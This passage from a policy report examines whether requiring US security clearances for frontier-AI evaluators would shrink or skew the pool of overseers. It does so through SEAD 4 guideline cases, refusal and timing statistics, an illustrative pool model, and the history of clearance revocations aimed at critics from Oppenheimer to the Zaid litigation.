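Under the text of SEAD 4, she should get her clearance, because none of the thirteen guidelines lists disagreement with policy as a concern. Her job could raise a question under Guideline L if her employer publishes on defence or protected technology, but the same would be true for a colleague who supports the government.

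Published decisions are less helpful for the critic than for the other candidates. A judge rules on the concerns the government alleges, and the government has to fit those concerns to the guidelines. If an official disliked the critic's columns, the file would probably mention her "judgement" or "reliability" instead, and a reader of the decision might never know that the columns had mattered.

An administration can also act in ways the guidelines don't provide for. According to TRT World's *Gabbard revokes 37 security clearances over Obama-era Russia intel report*, the director of national intelligence revoked 37 people's clearances in August 2025 over allegations that they had politicised or mishandled intelligence, and the group included signatories of a 2019 statement backing an impeachment inquiry. The critic is eligible under the guidelines, but she would have reason to wonder how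 long she would remain so.

### An academic with Chinese co-authors and relatives

The academic was born in Shanghai, became a US citizen in 2012 and is now a professor of computer science in Illinois. Her parents still live in Shanghai. She has written six papers with researchers at Chinese universities.

Foreign contacts raise a concern under Guideline B only if they create a heightened risk of pressure, manipulation or divided loyalty. Adjudicators also consider which country is involved, including whether it is known to target Americans to obtain secrets. In one 2026 case at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, the government's lawyer asked the judge to take notice of official facts about China and its relations with the United States. The government submitted four exhibits and the applicant submitted fifteen. An academic without the time or money to assemble that much evidence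 would be at a disadvantage.

Two published decisions show how hard it is to predict the result:

- In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 17-03488* (2018), an applicant with relatives in Taiwan and China mitigated the concern and got his clearance.
- In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 20-01188* (2022), the judge found that an applicant with family ties to China through his spouse had not "fully" mitigated the risk, and denied the clearance.

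Both applicants represented themselves. The word "fully" suggests that the second applicant had answered part of the concern and lost on the rest.

Judges can consider very small details. In a case the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (2012) decided under earlier guidelines, the judge recorded that the applicant had no bank account in China, that he and his wife gave his mother-in-law about $500 a year, and that his father had served in the Chinese military. The judge also noted that, during a family visit, the applicant had lectured on his published computation papers at a Chinese university that specialised in railways.

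Ordinary academic work turns up in other cases too. In one Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals case, the applicant had co-written an article as a master's student in China. In another, a professor had spent two or three hours a week on a company with a former PhD student, a Chinese national, and had told his university about it. In a third, a retired American professor had taken a two-year post in Hong Kong at the invitation of an old friend (Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, 2016). A judge who records these facts isn't necessarily holding them against anyone. Still, an academic who applies can expect to explain friendships and papers that are unremarkable in her field.

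Her co-authors are probably a smaller problem than her parents, because joint papers are public and she can stop writing them. Outside the clearance system, Berkeley Lab's *International Affiliations/Foreign Engagements Guidance* generally permits co-authorship with researchers in countries of risk on fundamental research that the Energy Department funds, provided that each side does and pays for its own work. Her best argument about her parents under Guideline B is that her career, home and loyalties in the US are strong enough for her to resist any pressure exerted through her parents. That argument might work if her father is a retired schoolteacher, but it would be much harder to make if he is a retired official of the security ministry.

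### A former employee who leaked safety records

The last candidate used to work at a frontier lab. She gave a journalist confidential records showing that the company had released a model before finishing the safety tests it had promised. The records contained no classified information, and the story was accurate.

She would have a harder time getting a clearance than the other three. Protected information under Guideline K includes a company's proprietary information, and the guideline lists giving it to the media as an example of improper disclosure. Guideline E separately covers releasing proprietary information and breaking a written commitment to an employer, such as a confidentiality agreement, so a single act could raise several concerns.

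Guideline K has four mitigating conditions: the breach was old, rare or unusual; the person responded well to retraining; the training or instructions were poor; or the breach was accidental and promptly reported. She understood the rules and leaked the records deliberately, so only the passage of time or unusual circumstances could help her. None of the four conditions covers a public-interest motive. The whole-person judgement can consider it, because motivation is one of its nine factors, but the motive would have to outweigh a guideline written almost exactly for cases like hers.

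A single incident does not necessarily rule out a clearance. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 20-00570* (2022), the judge accepted that the applicant's one problem with protected information was isolated, but his overall employment record and his lack of candour during vetting remained unmitigated concerns. This was not a whistleblower case, so it offers little evidence of how a judge would treat good motives. It does suggest that the former employee should be completely open about what she did, though unfortunately that might include saying that she would do it again.

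She would have a better case if she had taken the records to a regulator under a whistleblower law, because she could then argue that the recipient was authorised to have them. That would weaken the concern itself.

The guidelines are partly right about her. She has shown that she will expose a lab that breaks its promises, which is useful in an overseer. But she has also shown that she will break a confidentiality agreement when she thinks it's justified, so a lab has good reason to worry about letting her see its model weights. Any vetting scheme would have to deal with that conflict, but SEAD 4's mitigating conditions give an adjudicator little help in telling a careful whistleblower from a careless leaker.

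### How UK vetting differs

British vetting relies less on citizenship and more on residence. The two main levels are Security Check, for regular access to Secret material, and Developed Vetting, for regular access to Top Secret material. A Security Check usually requires about five years of UK residence and Developed Vetting about ten, so that investigators have enough of a record to examine. Departments can make exceptions to both requirements.

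A foreign national can hold a Security Check, but nationality can limit which jobs they can do. Departments can reserve sensitive posts for British citizens, and some material is for British eyes only. Developed Vetting is harder for foreigners to get in practice because more of the posts that need it have these restrictions.

The AI Security Institute has generally asked for less than either in its job adverts. It has required the government's baseline check, which covers identity, the right to work, employment history and criminal records, and has preferred candidates who could also pass a Counter Terrorist Check. It has also invited applications from people who don't meet the normal civil service nationality rules. Requirements vary by post, and some posts need a higher level of vetting, so a candidate should check the current advert.

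A French evaluator who has lived in London for six years could be considered for a Security Check, whereas six years in San Francisco wouldn't make her eligible for a US clearance. But the UK's residence rule can be an obstacle for the people who know most about how frontier labs work. For example, a British engineer who comes home after eight years at a Californian lab may have too little recent history in the UK, despite her citizenship.

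UK vetting also leaves officials room to make judgements about activism. The government's vetting policy covers involvement in efforts to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy "by political, industrial or violent means". Ordinary campaigning falls well short of that, but "political" is a vague word, and officials have discretion over how to apply it.

### Exclusion by rule, by discretion and by reputation

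Foreign experts face a written exclusion under the US rule, but the rule doesn't list activists, critics or academics as categories. The other written exclusions cover current drug users and, for access to compartmented information, special access programmes and nuclear data, people who have served at least a year in prison on a sentence of more than a year, been dishonourably discharged or been ruled mentally incompetent. Agencies can waive the prison, discharge and incompetence exclusions in deserving cases.

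Clearance decisions for the activist, the academic and the former employee depend mostly on the adjudicator's discretion. Each has a recognised concern to overcome, and different adjudicators could plausibly reach different decisions about the same person. Someone designing an oversight rule can't assume that these people will be refused clearance, but it would be equally unwise to plan a four-month project that depends on their getting it.

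Walsh and colleagues list several exclusions that many people believe in but that aren't in the rule. The government has no blacklist of countries that an applicant can't have visited or have connections in. Bankruptcy, an arrest, therapy or past marijuana use doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. Dual citizens don't have to give up their second citizenship or destroy their foreign passport, although some departments demanded this before 2017, which may explain why the belief persists.

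The federal office that manages vetting reform paid for this guidance, and that office had an interest in encouraging applicants. SEAD 4 still supports most of the guidance, but the section on dual citizenship is slightly too generous. It describes a second citizenship from any country as not disqualifying. Under Guideline C, this is true only if there is no objective sign of concealment or of a conflict with US interests.

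The guidelines also don't require clearance applicants to agree with the government, but a critic who believes they do might not look for a sponsor.

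## How to estimate who is lost from the pool

A critic who never looks for a sponsor won't appear in any count of refusals. To estimate what a clearance rule would do to the pool of overseers, a rule-maker has to count four kinds of loss separately:

- people who are ineligible, mostly because they aren't US citizens
- people who could apply but don't, because they're reluctant or can't find a sponsor
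- people who apply and whom an agency refuses
- people who get a clearance too late for the work

Testing whether clearances screen out critics also requires comparing the share of critics removed with the share of everyone else removed. A rule that removed half of each group would leave a smaller pool with the same mix of opinion.

### How many evaluators are US citizens

Most of the available research covers where AI researchers were born or educated. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that roughly 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Just Security. The same article cites figures from the think tank MacroPolo that 38 per cent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years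 earlier, and that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. The last figure looks high, considering how much AI research Chinese institutions do, so it is worth checking MacroPolo's sample before using it.

None of these figures measures the share of researchers without US citizenship. CSET's 70 per cent includes naturalised Americans and US-born people who studied abroad. MacroPolo's measure can undercount non-citizens, because a Canadian with a first degree from MIT counts as US-educated but would ordinarily be ineligible for a clearance. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus 2025) reports that non-citizens earn most US doctorates in AI-related fields. This is a little closer to the share we need, but some of those graduates later become citizens and others leave the country.

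CSET's figure can give a rough range if we assume that everyone outside the 70 per cent is a citizen. If half of the 70 per cent are also citizens, 65 per cent of leading US-based researchers meet the citizenship requirement. If only a fifth are, 44 per cent meet it.

Evaluators may differ in citizenship from researchers in general, so a rule-maker should ask METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and similar groups about their staff's citizenship. Just Security notes that company-level figures for the labs aren't public, but evaluation groups know who they employ, and there are only a few dozen groups to ask.

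### How often agencies refuse people

Refusals are rare in most of the published data, although nobody publishes a single national rate. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, an article for a job board for people with clearances, has the best collection of figures. It reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) closed 836,461 cases in fiscal 2021 and recorded 1,810 denials and revocations, or about 0.2 per cent. This figure doesn't measure an applicant's chance of refusal, because the cases include people who already held clearances and decisions unrelated to classified information.

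In fiscal 2015, the last year for which the government published rates by named agency, the CIA denied clearance to 8.5 per cent of candidates and the National Security Agency to 6.1 per cent, while the FBI and the State Department each denied it to 0.1 per cent. Part of the gap arose because the FBI and the State Department could drop a candidate at an earlier suitability check, which they didn't count as a clearance denial.

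A rule-maker who counts only formal refusals could miss people who gave up or whose sponsor dropped them. In *An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities*, Lo, Ciani and colleagues (2023) looked at 420,600 Navy Department personnel whose cases were under adjudication between 2017 and 2019. Of these, 93.5 per cent received a favourable result and 0.5 per cent a denial or revocation. The remaining 6 per cent had a "neutral" result, which includes pending cases, administrative withdrawals and cases where the agency lost jurisdiction. This neutral group was eleven times as large as the refused group, though many of the people in it may have changed jobs.

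The reasons for refusal also matter for the screening claim. Jones gives a breakdown of 486 denials of contractors' staff in 2017, in which officials could cite several guidelines for one case:

| Concern | Denials citing it |
|---|---|
| Money | 378 |
| Personal conduct | 102 |
| Drugs | 66 |
| Criminal conduct | 63 |
| Foreign influence | 33 |
| Foreign preference | 23 |

Allegiance to the United States doesn't appear in the list of denials, which is mild evidence that agencies don't openly refuse people for their politics. But the guideline an official cites may not be the real reason for a denial. The 486 cases also come from one programme and part of one year, and there is no matching count of applicants, so nobody can use them to calculate how often people with relatives in China are refused.

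These statistics have errors as well as gaps. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checked 305 official clearance statistics from 2024 and found 63 per cent of them inaccurate or incomplete (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025). The seven agencies in its sample don't represent the whole government, but they report on more than 90 per cent of people with clearances.

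### Whether ethnicity and foreign ties affect the outcome

Piquado, Beaghley and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process*, could not test for racial disparities because the clearance process doesn't collect data on race. Their RAND report instead identifies ways bias could arise, focusing on Black Americans. Debt, drug and criminal records may reflect unequal treatment elsewhere in society, and adjudicators may give more benefit of the doubt to applicants like themselves. A follow-up, RAND's *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce*, found that parts of the forms and guidelines could also contribute to bias. Both reports describe plausible risks without measuring their effect.

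Lo and colleagues matched clearance records to military personnel files to work around the missing data. They found no conclusive differences by race, ethnicity or gender. For service members, they could also compare birthplace and citizenship at birth. Agencies denied or revoked the clearances of 0.56 per cent of those who weren't citizens at birth and 0.52 per cent of those who were, a difference that could easily be chance.

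This study is the best direct evidence here on unequal outcomes, and it's fairly reassuring, though less so for an academic with parents in Shanghai. It grouped countries by terrorism risk and by whether they had a Muslim majority, which are poor proxies for adjudicators' concerns about Chinese espionage. It recorded where people were born but not where their relatives live, and the service members had already met the Navy's enlistment standards. It also didn't test whether some groups waited longer. The results were surprisingly uniform, with almost no difference by age or between sailors and contractors, so the study is worth repeating elsewhere, as Lo and colleagues recommend.

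None of these studies recorded anyone's political views.

### How long a clearance takes in 2026

Processing times vary a lot depending on who counts and what they count:

| Period and coverage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021, whole process, government-wide | 74 days | 141 days |
| October to December 2025, whole process, government-wide | 92 days | 205 days |
| January to March 2026, investigation only, fastest 90 per cent | 44 days | 57 days |
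| DCSA's latest contractor averages, all cases | 176 days for investigation and decision | 243 days |

The figures for late 2025 come from Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, which notes that the government first published the Secret figure as 104 days and later changed it to 92 without explanation. The investigation times come from the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, and ClearanceJobs reported the contractor averages.

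The contractor averages are probably the best guide for an evaluator at a private nonprofit, because the government-wide averages include a very large number of military recruits (ClearanceJobs, *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process*, 2026). At 243 days, a Top Secret clearance would take about twice as long as Apollo Research's four-month assignment at OpenAI, and the wait for a Secret clearance would also outlast it.

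The early 2021 figures are probably too low. From fiscal 2020 to 2024, DCSA was supposed to leave the slowest tenth of cases out of its averages, but it also left out the slowest tenth at each stage. GAO found that this made the process look faster than it was. The official figures also excluded the time applicants spent filling in and correcting their forms, which could add up to 15 days.

Leaving out the slowest tenth of cases makes it especially hard to estimate who drops out of the pool, because someone with relatives, jobs and co-authors in three countries is more likely to have a slow case than someone who has always lived in Virginia. Government Executive's *Is the Security Clearance Process Keeping Diverse Candidates from Fed Jobs?* (2022) reported that intelligence officials were reviewing delays in the slowest tenth. It raised the question of whether bias was weeding out qualified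 candidates. DCSA's newer averages include these cases, but an applicant with foreign ties still can't tell from an average how long her own case will take.

### People who never apply

The evidence on self-selection is very thin. Lo and colleagues found few differences between racial, ethnic and gender groups, and suggest this might be because enlistment standards and clearance criteria discourage people with debts or a history of drug offences from applying. They didn't measure this effect.

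Critics of the government could avoid cleared work for other reasons. They may expect to be refused, dislike continuous monitoring, or worry about restrictions on what they can publish. Some would apply if a sponsor asked them, and others would decline. An estimate should separate these two groups if possible, because finding more sponsors would add applicants only from the first.

### An example with 100 evaluators

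Suppose 100 people have the skills to evaluate a frontier lab, and a new rule requires all of them to hold a US clearance. Every input below is an assumption chosen to show the method, not an estimate of the real field.

- **Assumption 1:** 20 of the 100 are public critics of the government.
- **Assumption 2:** 45 per cent of the critics and 45 per cent of the others are US citizens.
- **Assumption 3:** among the citizens, 30 per cent of critics and 70 per cent of others would apply.
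- **Assumption 4:** agencies would clear 85 per cent of the critics who apply and 97 per cent of the others.

| Stage | Critics | Others | Total | Critics' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| US citizens | 9 | 36 | 45 | 20% |
| Apply | 2.7 | 25.2 | 27.9 | 10% |
| Cleared | 2.3 | 24.4 | 26.7 | 9% |

The citizenship requirement removes 55 people, another 17 or so don't apply, and agencies refuse only about one. About 27 people remain, and the critics' share falls from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent. If agencies approved every applicant, the pool would grow to 28 people and the critics' share would rise by about one percentage point.

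This happens even though the example assumes that agencies refuse critics at a high rate. The assumed rate of 15 per cent is higher than any the government published for a named agency in fiscal 2015. Refusals still remove few critics from the pool because few get far enough for an agency to refuse them.

A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a clearance rule is harmless. In this example, an official could truthfully report that agencies had approved 96 per cent of applicants, even though the rule had removed almost nine in ten of the critics.

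### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones affect the size of the pool and which affect its mix:

| Change | People left | Critics' share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 9% |
| 65 per cent of both groups are citizens | 39 | 9% |
| 30 per cent of critics and 49 per cent of others are citizens | 28 | 5% |
| Critics apply as often as others | 30 | 18% |
| Only 10 per cent of critics apply | 25 | 3% |
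| Agencies clear critics as often as others | 27 | 10% |
| Agencies clear only half of critics | 26 | 5% |
| Only a fifth of each group is cleared in time | 5 | 9% |

A loss that affects both groups equally makes the pool smaller without changing its mix. The mix depends on the ratio between the two groups at each stage, so the number of critics for each non-critic at the end is:

20/80 × 45/45 × 30/70 × 85/97 ≈ 0.09

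The citizenship ratio is 1, so it changes nothing, and the refusal ratio of 0.88 makes only a small difference. The application ratio is 0.43 and accounts for most of the fall. If critics applied as often as everyone else, agencies would have to refuse nearly 60 per cent of them to match the effect of the lower application rate.

The application rates are also the least certain inputs. The example shows that self-selection could remove most of the critics who are citizens, but it is not evidence that the 30 per cent figure is right. If critics were as willing to apply as their colleagues, the screening claim would be much weaker, at least for citizens.

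Citizenship has the largest effect on the size of the pool when there's plenty of time. It could also change the share of critics in the pool if foreign experts are more likely to criticise the US government, or less likely to because they depend on a visa. For a short assignment, delays in getting a clearance could matter just as much. If only a fifth of the 27 people already hold a clearance or can get one in time, about five are left. The share of critics would fall further if their cases took longer, or if fewer of them already held clearances from earlier government work.

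### Why a smaller pool might still be mixed

About 5.4 million people were eligible for classified access or a sensitive position in October 2022, according to GAO. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) reports that the agency continuously vetted about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors in fiscal 2025. Neither count measures political views, but a group of several million soldiers, engineers, civil servants and contractors almost certainly includes supporters and opponents of any administration, which suggests that people can hold a clearance without agreeing with the government.

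This is a good argument against the idea that only loyalists would be left. Even in the example, two of the 27 remaining evaluators are public critics, and many of the others may disagree with the government without saying so in print. An overseer also doesn't need to criticize the government to find a serious fault in a lab's safety tests.

Very few of the millions of people with security clearances could evaluate a frontier model. Those who could may well work at a national laboratory or a defence contractor, so recruiting them might preserve a range of opinions but make the pool more financially dependent on the government.

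A smaller share of critics in the pool would also make each team less likely to include one. A team of six chosen at random from the original 100 would have about a 75 per cent chance of including at least one public critic. If the team came from the remaining 27, the chance would be about 40 per cent. Whoever chooses the team could avoid this by deliberately including a critic, if one is available and has the right skills.

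### What data would settle the question

The cheapest step would be an anonymous survey of staff at the evaluation groups. It should ask about their citizenship, existing clearances and public criticism of the government, whether they would apply if a sponsor offered to pay, and why not if they wouldn't. Stated intentions are unreliable, since someone who says she would refuse may still apply when her job depends on it. Even so, a survey would be much better than guessing the two application rates that most affect the result.

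The government could publish data on refusals that it should already have. Since December 2019, the law has required a report to four congressional committees with counts of favourable and unfavourable decisions, according to Jones, but the government has released no edition publicly since April 2020. A useful version would separate new applicants from existing holders, break down the results by guideline and include people who withdrew. Records requests can fill some gaps. American Oversight's *DOD Records of Security Clearance Revocations and Suspensions* (2025) came from a request to DCSA for the number of clearances revoked or suspended since January 2025.

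Independent researchers could follow a group of evaluators who consent to take part, and compare how many critics and non-critics apply, get a clearance and start work on time. Agencies shouldn't start recording applicants' politics to make this research easier. If a lab or an agency introduces a clearance requirement, it should record the composition of the pool beforehand and ask everyone who drops out why they left. A sample of a few hundred evaluators at most would be too small to detect a slight bias in refusals, but it should be large enough to show whether critics are less than half as likely as non-critics to apply.

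## How governments have used clearance decisions against critics

Government officials can revoke an overseer's clearance. Whether that power gives the government control over the overseer depends on how officials have used it and whether a court would stop them. The American record is especially useful because it includes open attempts to punish critics and almost 70 years of litigation about clearances.

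### The loyalty programmes of 1947 and 1953

In March 1947 President Truman signed Executive Order 9835, which set up loyalty checks for civilian employees across the executive branch. Agencies had to dismiss anyone they had reasonable grounds to believe was disloyal. Evidence could include "sympathetic association" with any organisation the Attorney General had listed as subversive. Accused employees could have a hearing and bring a lawyer, but investigators could refuse to name their informants.

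President Eisenhower replaced the programme in April 1953 with Executive Order 10450, which made dismissal easier. Agencies could dismiss a person if they were not satisfied that employing them was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", even if they did not doubt the person's loyalty. Heavy drinking or homosexuality could count against an employee. Clearance decisions still use almost the same "clearly consistent" test.

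Agencies dismissed about 2,700 people between 1947 and 1956, and about 12,000 resigned, according to a commonly cited estimate. Some of those who resigned probably had other reasons, but counting only dismissals would likely miss most of the effect.

Scientists in industry and universities faced similar checks if their work required a clearance. Edward Condon, a physicist who had campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy, was director of the National Bureau of Standards in 1948 when a congressional committee called him a weak link in atomic security. Officials cleared him repeatedly. In July 1954, when he was research director at the glass company Corning, he got another clearance for military work, but the Navy Secretary suspended it in October. Condon withdrew his application rather than face more reviews, and he lost the work even though no one had ever formally found him to be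 a risk.

Clearance decisions could also damage the government's own security. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist Party membership, though nobody ever charged him with spying. After five years of restrictions on his movements, he went to China and led its missile programme.

### The Oppenheimer case

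J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs. From 1947 to 1952 he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. In October 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds. President Truman went ahead anyway. Oppenheimer stayed on as a consultant with access to secrets, but he had made enemies, including Lewis Strauss, who became the AEC's chairman in 1953.

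That November, a former congressional aide named William Borden wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Most of Borden's evidence was old, and the AEC had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947 after reviewing his file. Eisenhower nevertheless ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access. He could have resigned quietly, but Oppenheimer asked for a hearing.

The AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, made 24 allegations against Oppenheimer, 23 of them about his links to communists, mostly in the late 1930s and early 1940s. His wife, his brother and a former girlfriend had all belonged to the Communist Party. The most damaging allegation concerned a 1943 incident in which a friend mentioned a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he took months to report the approach and then told security officers a false story that hid his friend's role.

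The remaining allegation was about Oppenheimer's policy advice. Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had continued to oppose the hydrogen bomb after Truman's decision and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

A three-man board held Oppenheimer's hearing over four weeks in April and May 1954, and it was badly unfair. The FBI listened to his conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to the Atomic Energy Commission. The board read the investigators' files in advance, but his lawyers couldn't. His lead lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed classified matters.

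The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority cited his associations, his lack of candour and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, which they found "disturbing". His advice on the bomb counted against him because they thought work would have started sooner if he had supported it enthusiastically.

On 29 June 1954, a day before Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire, the AEC's commissioners voted four to one to uphold the decision against him. In the majority opinion, Strauss relied on "fundamental defects in his character" and Oppenheimer's associations, and denied that the commissioners had attached any importance to his views on the bomb. Nichols had sent the commissioners a revised case that put more weight on Oppenheimer's honesty, and Oppenheimer's lawyers had no chance to answer it.

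Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department succeeded the AEC, vacated the decision on 16 December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death. She concluded that the AEC's process was flawed and broke the agency's own regulations, and that later evidence had revealed more of the bias against him. In her order, she also cited historical evidence that the AEC's leaders had wanted to discredit him in public debates over nuclear weapons.

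The case is a mixed example of punishment for dissent, because Oppenheimer had lied to security officers. An adjudicator could count that lie against him today under the personal conduct guideline. But officials knew about it when they cleared him in 1947, and it had become no more serious since. By 1953 he had made powerful enemies, and they could use the old file to remove him. An AI overseer with a complicated past could be vulnerable in the same way, even if adjudicators had already accepted her explanation.

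### From Greene to Egan

The Supreme Court limited the government's power to revoke clearances in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). In 1953, the Navy had revoked the clearance of William Greene, an aeronautical engineer and executive at a Navy contractor, over alleged communist associations. It relied partly on statements from people he could neither identify nor question. His employer let him go because he couldn't do his job without a clearance, and he ended up working as a draftsman for about a quarter of his former salary.

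The Court ruled for Greene because it found that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised a system that took away people's livelihoods without letting them confront their accusers. It did not decide whether the Constitution would allow such a system if either of them did authorise it.

Eisenhower responded in February 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which gave contractors' staff the right to a written statement of reasons, a hearing and representation by a lawyer, along with a limited right to question witnesses. The hearings at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals come from this order. In 1995, Executive Order 12968 gave clearance applicants and holders in general a written explanation, a chance to reply and an appeal to a panel. Both orders let agency heads withhold some of these protections for national security reasons, and a president can amend either order.

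Thomas Egan lost his job at a naval facility after the Navy refused him a clearance, mainly because of his criminal record. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews federal dismissals. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but couldn't decide for itself whether Egan was a security risk.

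The justices reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might reveal secrets, possibly under pressure, and that outsiders lack the expertise to judge it. Mondaq's *Security-Clearance Decisions And Employment Claims In The Space And Defense Sectors* notes that the Court looked for clear authorisation from Congress and found none. Congress could therefore provide for more review.

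Later courts had to decide whether *Egan* also blocks claims under the Constitution. The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, has drawn a line between how officials reach a decision and whether the decision is right:

- In *Greenberg* (1993), the court agreed to hear a claim that questions in the vetting process violated employees' rights to privacy and against self-incrimination.
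- In *Rattigan* (2012), it allowed a discrimination claim to proceed on the theory that an FBI employee had knowingly given false information to the security staff.
- In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), it refused to hear constitutional claims, including one about free speech, because they attacked the reasons for a particular revocation.

*Lee* makes it harder for an overseer to argue in court that an agency revoked her clearance because of a critical report. If a trained adjudicator considered her case and found her untrustworthy, a court in Washington probably won't examine whether the report was the real reason.

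### The revocations of 2025 and 2026

President Trump began revoking critics' clearances on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of John Bolton, his former national security adviser, and of former intelligence officials who had signed a letter about Hunter Biden's laptop before the 2020 election. He accused the signatories of using their intelligence credentials to influence the election.

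A second list followed in March. According to ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026), it included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton, Liz Cheney and New York's attorney general, Letitia James. Trump's stated reason was that their access was "no longer in the national interest". In August, the director of national intelligence issued a list of 37 more people.

In April 2025, Trump also ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs and suspend those of staff at his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. Krebs had run the government's cybersecurity agency and had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. He resigned from SentinelOne a week after the order. An evaluation group that depends on cleared staff could also have their clearances suspended if one colleague offended the president, even though the others had said nothing.

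Trump's orders against Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey stripped the firms' employees of clearances, tried to bar their lawyers from federal buildings and targeted their clients' government contracts. The stated reasons included Perkins Coie's work for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and Jenner & Block's hiring of a former prosecutor who had investigated Trump, according to Law&Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*.

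All four firms sued and won in 2025. Four judges, appointed by presidents of both parties, separately found that the orders violated free speech and other constitutional rights, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *US appeals court questions Trump’s push to punish major law firms* (2026). The government told the D.C. Circuit on 2 March 2026 that it would drop its appeals, but changed its mind within 24 hours, Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal* reports.

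The court heard the appeals on 14 May. The firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, argued that Trump had skipped the usual assessment of each person under the thirteen guidelines. He gave the example of a Perkins Coie lawyer who had received a clearance in February 2025 after an exhaustive individual review, according to The Texas Lawbook. The government's lawyer told the judges that a president could revoke a clearance because of the holder's race or religion, or because the holder refused to pay a $1 million bribe, and that no court could review the decision (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). He said the remedies were impeachment, elections and new legislation.

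*Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (Simson, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit had not ruled by 19 November, when Clement said the government might go to the Supreme Court if it lost.

**Mark Zaid** is a Washington lawyer who represents government whistleblowers and had held a clearance for more than two decades. One of his clients made the complaint about Trump and Ukraine that led to Trump's first impeachment. Zaid's case is probably the closest to an overseer's, because he needed classified access to help people challenge the government.

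In February 2025, the lawyer Mark Zaid sued on behalf of FBI employees who feared reprisals for investigating the attack on the US Capitol. Four days later, a news report named him as a target for clearance revocation. In March, Trump included him on a list of people who were to lose their clearances, and agencies revoked his by letter. Without it, he couldn't see a whistleblower complaint that he had helped a client file.

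In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the revocation of Zaid's security clearance on 23 December 2025. The government admitted that no agency had assessed Zaid individually, and Ali found that the only reason for the revocation was Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government. Ali ruled that he could hear the case because Zaid was challenging the lack of an assessment, so *Greenberg* applied rather than *Lee*.

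Ali found that Zaid would probably succeed on three constitutional claims: retaliation for protected speech, denial of due process, and interference with his clients' right to choose their lawyer. The ruling was a preliminary injunction, not a final judgment. It did not restore the clearance of any of the other 14 people on the list, according to Associated Press' *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (2025).

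Zaid got his access back in January 2026, and the government appealed. Its central argument, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026), is that the executive alone decides who may see secrets. Zaid's lawyers reply in *Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee Mark S. Zaid* (Lowell, Hayes-Deats and colleagues, 2026) that the government no longer disputes the finding that it never assessed him. The same three judges heard his case and the law firms' appeals on the same day, and spent much of his hearing on whether courts could get involved at all, according to Law&Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*. There was no public sign of a decision by late November.

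The most recent prominent case, that of Frank Kendall, is harder to judge. Kendall, Air Force secretary under Biden, became an outspoken critic of Trump. In 2026 he told reporters he was worried about how quickly the government had modified a jet from Qatar to serve as Air Force One. On 7 August a Pentagon spokesman announced on social media that Kendall had lost his clearance for disclosing classified information about the aircraft to a media outlet.

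Kendall denies this. He told CNN that he knew nothing about the jet and had only compared its cost and timeline with those of the other presidential aircraft, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Faces Embarrassing Legal Fight After Air Force One Blowup*. He learned of the revocation from the announcement, and the Pentagon hasn't specified what he disclosed. In mid-August, Zaid, now Kendall's lawyer, was preparing a lawsuit for him and others who had lost clearances since January 2025, according to Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026).

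Unlike Trump's March list, the Pentagon's announcement gave an ordinary security reason. If Kendall did reveal secrets, most people would agree that he should lose his access. Outsiders can't tell whether he did, and a court may never look at the evidence.

### What the rulings protect

A court is more likely to review how the government made a decision than whether the decision was right:

| What the government does | Will a court hear the case? |
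|---|---|
| Asks unconstitutional questions during vetting | Yes, under *Greenberg* |
| Revokes a clearance without assessing the person | Yes, according to the trial judges in Washington; the appeals are pending |
| Assesses the person and finds a security risk | Generally not, under *Egan* and *Lee*, even if she alleges retaliation |
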